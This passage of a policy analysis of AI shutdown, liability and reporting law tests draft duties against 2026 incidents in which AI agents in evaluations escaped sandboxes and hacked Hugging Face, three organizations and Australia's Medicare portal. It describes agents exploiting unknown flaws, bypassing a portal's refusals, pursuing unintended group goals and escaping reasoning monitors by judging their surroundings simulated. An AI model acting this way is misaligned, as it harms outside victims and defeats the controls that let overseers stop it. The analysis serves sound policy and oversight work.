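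If an evaluator takes three days to report an imminent risk, the Secretary could serve a provisional order the afternoon the report arrives. Under AEGIS, if the department then took a week to prepare its petition and the judge took three weeks to decide, the model could run for 31 days in total. Judges can move much faster in an emergency, but a technical dispute in which the judge defers to neither the department nor the evaluators is likely to take time.

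The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, because a developer can't ask a court to review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaces it. A mistaken order could close a model for 45 days before any judge considered the evidence, compared with 18 days for the June export order on Fable. That order came with little explanation, so Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model at once but require a judge to review the evidence within a week. It should tell the judge to weigh both the danger of releasing the model and the harm of keeping it closed.

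Two further clauses in the FRONTIER Act are worth copying. An order extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade a suspension by distilling the model into a smaller one. An order can also restrict a particular use or group of users, and must describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. A hospital might then keep its access while the developer fixes the function that caused the concern.

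The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want an emergency power. Jacobs describes it as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promises due process for developers. Her phrase sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. If the statute used the same words, officials could act on a danger to 20 people, but developers would find it harder to predict when officials might act. The sponsors would let states adopt stronger protections, so a California shutdown power could exist alongside the federal one, whereas the leaked version of AEGIS would rule out such a state power.

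California's power is still only a recommendation. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through and that the legislature returns on December 7. The recommendations would also require companies to have outsiders verify their shutdown procedures. Otherwise, the state might not discover that an order doesn't work until after issuing it.

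### Paying for the harm

The logistics company can already sue for negligence, but it would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. In the RAND report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that existing law already exposes AI developers to considerable liability, particularly if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices. They also found that the law differs from state to state and that it is very uncertain how courts would apply it.

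The argument for developing negligence law is that it needs no compute threshold or new agency. Because it is a flexible standard, it can also cover escape methods that legislators haven't foreseen. Lawsuits force developers to hand over internal documents, which can show what their staff knew. Wiblin says that California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks. If that case reaches judgment, it may clarify for developers what reasonable care requires.

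Courts often refuse to compensate financial losses when the person suing has suffered no injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied a neighborhood. If an AI agent disabled a payment network, thousands of shops might be unable to recover their lost sales for the same reason.

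Under strict liability, as in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken care. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness from records that the developer controls, and the developer would have to take into account the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposed this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

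Both forms of liability run into difficulty if the developer can't pay. Suppose a disaster would cost $200 billion and the developer could pay at most $40 billion. A precaution that costs $500 million would reduce the chance of the disaster from 1.5% to 1%. It prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, so the developer should take it. But its own expected payments look quite different:

| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving to the developer |
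|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $600 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| Negligence, if victims can always prove fault | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |
| Negligence, if they can prove it half the time | $300 million | $0 | $300 million |

Strict liability gives the developer no financial reason to take the precaution here, because spending $500 million on it saves only $200 million. Negligence does if courts always recognize when the precaution is missing, since a developer that takes it then owes nothing. Steven Shavell described this difference in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Negligence loses its advantage if victims can prove fault only half the time, which is a realistic worry when the evidence is technical and a company that has shut down may no longer have its logs.

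Compensation looks worse under either rule. Victims would receive at most 20 cents for each dollar of harm under strict liability, and nothing under negligence if the developer had taken reasonable care. Joint and several liability helps if another responsible company has money, but even if a cloud company could contribute $100 billion, victims would still be $60 billion short. The civil penalties that Jacobs promises in the SAFE AI Act would not reduce this shortfall, because penalties normally go to the government.

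Compulsory insurance could reduce the gap. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. An AI insurer might also act as another inspector by refusing to cover developers with poor isolation. But $16 billion would cover only about 8% of the losses from a $200 billion disaster, and insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing AI risks.

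Military use may leave another gap in liability. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns that legal protections written for conventional weapons and equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk. A liability statute would need to specify whether a developer keeps that protection when it sells the same model to the Pentagon and to the public.

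In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should collect some of the money before a disaster by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the weekend breakout carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster, the developer would owe an extra $20 million, or 500 times the logistics company's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the actual damages would satisfy due process. Nine times the loss here is $360,000. A legislature could try to avoid this limit by imposing the $20 million as a civil penalty, but a regulator would have to estimate the probability of disaster and defend that estimate in court.

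## Testing draft duties against incidents of 2026

Legislators can check a draft duty against past events. Fairly detailed facts are available for three cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other people's computers. Most of those facts come from the developers, and outsiders have checked only some of them.

### What happened in the three cases

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) contrasted Sol with "an even more capable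 pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on sale.

OpenAI ran the test environment itself and had put a barrier between the test computers and the internet, but the models got past it by using previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no changes to the public models on its site, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*. The agents also used four accounts on four other services and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

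Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made this public on July 21. OpenAI's two statements don't mention whether or when it told a government.

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. This was one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what OpenAI knew in May therefore rests mainly on its own investigation.

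#### Anthropic's models and three organizations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had broken into three real organizations, in one case as early as April. In a later assessment, Anthropic described the tests as ones it regularly runs before release, so probably none of the three models was on sale at the time.

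A contractor called Irregular ran the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open, so the models didn't have to get past any barrier.

Opus 4.7 did the most damage, downloading user data from a company's database and deleting records. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials it had collected to get into a security company's systems. The research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

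Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23, found the three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular and the victims on July 27. The two victims it had managed to reach by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions telling a government. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. METR has agreed to investigate all four.

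#### An OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

On June 18 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, but doesn't identify the model, so it is unclear whether customers could use the same model. The task was part of an internal capability evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

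OpenAI ran the agent and let it use the internet for its research, so none of OpenAI's barriers failed. The agent got around the portal's limits after the portal refused some of its requests. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. The company said the information involved included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

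In this case the victim was a government. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but OpenAI didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10, 84 days after the break-in. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

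### Five duties applied to the three cases

Four of the duties tested here are invented, and the fifth is the AI Kill Switch Act.

- **Facility.** "A developer shall test a covered model only at a site that the regulator has approved, and shall keep in place every barrier listed in the approval."
- **Release.** "From the day a developer first offers a model to anyone outside the company, it shall take reasonable care to keep the model from acting on other people's computers without permission."
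- **Compute, including internal use.** "A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations shall monitor everything the model does with tools, including in tests and internal work. It shall pause a run within 30 minutes of a serious warning unless it can show that the warning is false."
- **Capability, with a required result.** "If a model can break into computer systems without human help, as shown by tests that the developer has carried out or should have carried out, the developer shall ensure that the model takes no action on another person's computer without that person's authority."
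- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, in the text that its sponsor posted.

The answers in the table assume that all five had been in force since January 2026 and that regulators had written any rules they needed. They are analysis, since no court or regulator has applied these duties to these events. The companies' accounts don't give the models' training compute or cost, so it is an assumption that any model would have crossed a threshold for either.

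For "breached", compare the duty with what the developer actually did. For "outcome", suppose that the developer had tried to comply.

| Duty | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organizations | OpenAI and Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Applied: yes. Breached: probably not. Outcome: the same. | Applied: yes. Breached: yes. Noticed: probably, if someone checked the connections before the tests. Outcome: probably prevented. | Applied: yes, if this was a test. Breached: probably not. Outcome: the same. |
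| Release | Applied: only to Sol. Breached: possibly. Noticed: yes, by Hugging Face. Outcome: much the same. | Applied: no, if the tests came before release. Outcome: the same. | Applied: unclear. Breached: possibly. Noticed: not for weeks. Outcome: unclear. |
| Compute, including internal use | Applied: probably. Breached: yes. Noticed: only if an inspector checked which runs had monitors. Outcome: probably prevented. | Applied: probably. Breached: yes. Noticed: only if an inspector checked which runs had monitors. Outcome: depends on the monitor. | Applied: unclear. Breached: unclear. Outcome: unclear. |
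| Capability, with a required result | Applied: probably. Breached: yes. Noticed: yes, by Hugging Face within days. Outcome: unclear. | Applied: depends on the threshold. Breached: yes, if it applied. Noticed: only when Anthropic searched its records. Outcome: unclear. | Applied: unclear. Breached: yes, if it applied. Noticed: only when OpenAI searched its records. Outcome: unclear. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Applied: open to dispute. Breached: probably not. Outcome: probably the same. | Applied: probably not. Outcome: the same. | Applied: probably not, if this was a test. Breached: possibly, through a late report. Noticed: not before September. Outcome: an earlier report, but to Washington. |

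Three cases cannot show how often any of these designs would fail. They were discovered because a victim noticed or a developer searched its records, and undiscovered incidents may be quite different.

#### Where a rule about places works

The facility duty does best in the Anthropic case. An inspector, or Anthropic itself, could have found the open connection before the first test, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the duty has to bind the developer even when a contractor runs the site. Otherwise each company may assume the other has checked the connection, much as the organizations at Pirbright disagreed about who should pay for the drains.

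The same duty would have achieved little at OpenAI. The company had tested its barrier, and an inspector would probably have approved it, because nobody knew about the flaws. OpenAI describes its test computers as cloud virtual machines, so the regulator might also have had to approve other companies' data centers.

In the Medicare case the agent needed the internet to do its research, so any sensible approval would have allowed the connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem when Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

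#### One break-in, two legal answers

The release duty would probably cover Sol's copying of private data in the Hugging Face break-in, but not the research model's larger part in the same attack. OpenAI could also argue that the version of Sol in the test, which ran with reduced safeguards, was not the version it sold. In the Anthropic case, the duty's application would depend on whether the test came before or after release, although the victim would suffer the same harm either way.

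#### What monitoring would have changed

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. So a duty to monitor internal tests and pause after a serious warning would probably have prevented the breach. OpenAI has since adopted a similar 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts. But it improved its current monitoring system using what it learned from the incident, so its estimate may be optimistic.

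Anthropic's experience shows that a duty to monitor also needs to set a minimum quality for the monitors. When the company tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. A developer could comply with the invented duty by running a monitor like that on every test. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing each developer's monitors on records of past incidents.

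#### Breaches that nobody noticed

The capability duty produces the clearest breaches, since in all three cases a model acted on someone's computer without permission. It is less certain that the duty would have applied. OpenAI was still measuring the research model's hacking ability when the model broke out, so the regulator would have to rely on the words "should have carried out" and on the warning signs from May. Anthropic says its models used only basic methods, so a threshold set at expert hacking might not have covered some of those models.

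This duty also depends on someone noticing the breach. Anthropic had the records of the April incident for about three months before it looked for the break-in. OpenAI took up to 55 days to document the Medicare breach. A requirement to keep logs would not have helped in either case, because the records existed but nobody read them in time. The law should require developers to review their logs promptly. It should also require them to correct earlier reports, because Anthropic's July report was incomplete even though the company had searched for incidents.

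#### A report to the wrong government

If OpenAI became aware of the Medicare breach on August 12, the Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline would have required a report by August 27, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the US Department of Homeland Security, and the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. Australia is considering its own AI safety legislation for 2027 and could require developers to notify the owner of any computer their agents enter without permission.

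### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers the Hugging Face breach

In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published on July 23, the bill's sponsors wrote that Sol "went rogue" and that the bill addresses the problems the breach caused. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published on August 6, Lieu again cited unauthorized hacks of other companies as a reason to pass the bill this year.

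The posted draft is dated July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days later, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, so the drafters probably wrote the exclusion for testing without knowing about the case. The July 23 announcement also refers to a "deployed" model going rogue, but OpenAI had never deployed the model that did most of the damage.

#### The limit to systems offered to others

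The U.S. House text covers a company only if it makes "such technology" available to a third party and earned enough from it in the previous year. If a court applied this test to each model separately, OpenAI would owe no duties for the research model, which it didn't offer to anyone, or for Sol, which had no revenue in 2025.

If a court instead applied the test to all of OpenAI's covered systems together, the company would qualify through its commercial products, and its duties would probably extend to the research model. This reading is more likely, because the narrow one would exempt every new model until at least the following year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also settle the question by rule.

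#### The exclusion for testing

OpenAI has a good argument that the breach falls under the bill's exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its models were working through a fixed set of 898 hacking tasks, which sounds like structured testing. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods. "Other structured testing" must therefore lack at least one of these features, which could be the controlled environment.

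The department could reply that courts often limit a general phrase to things that resemble the specific example before it. A test that has spread to another company's servers doesn't much resemble red-teaming in a controlled environment. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their assigned tasks. A court could accept either argument.

The Secretary couldn't easily fix this problem by rule, because the power to update definitions applies to "covered entity" and "covered technology" but not to "covered incident" or "red-teaming".

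#### Whether it was a covered incident

Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the breach would have to fit one of the bill's four kinds of incident. OpenAI's accounts don't describe interference with a shutdown order, deaths or $100 million in damage. It would be hard to prove that the models concealed their actions from a monitor, because OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the tests.

That leaves loss of control, which depends on the system pursuing an unintended goal. In July OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, the goal it had given them. In August it reported that some agents had begun seeking access and information for the whole group instead of working on their own tasks, which looks much more like an unintended goal. Getting around the limits on internet access might also count as altering "safety restrictions" without permission, one of the bill's examples.

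The Anthropic case would fit this definition less easily, because the company found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond their assigned exercises. A model's aims are also hard to establish. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements.

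#### Whether the Act would have changed anything

A covered incident does not in itself violate the Act if the company can stop its system and reports on time. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, when it noticed the suspicious activity. If it became aware of the incident on July 20, it had until August 4 to report, so it could probably have complied by sending the department what it published on July 21. But the main attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. The ability to shut down the models didn't help then, because OpenAI didn't know it needed to use it.

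The Act might have done more in May. The first unauthorized messages and internet access that OpenAI describes occurred while it was training new research models. Training is probably not "structured testing", so the exclusion would be less of an obstacle. If OpenAI became aware of a covered incident on May 29, its report would have been due on June 13, four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The department could then have ordered a pause.

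This depends on the early activity counting as loss of control and on the Act reaching unreleased models, both of which are doubtful. The bill also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. One OpenAI team saw the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was.

Congress could remove two of the doubts with an amendment such as this:

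> A company that offers any covered technology to others has duties under this section for every covered technology it operates, including technology it has not released. For the purposes of this section, testing ends when the technology acts on a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part.

The second sentence would prevent developers from using the testing exclusion for any of the three break-ins. Congress would still need to add unauthorized access to the list of incidents, because the Medicare agent was arguably pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it.
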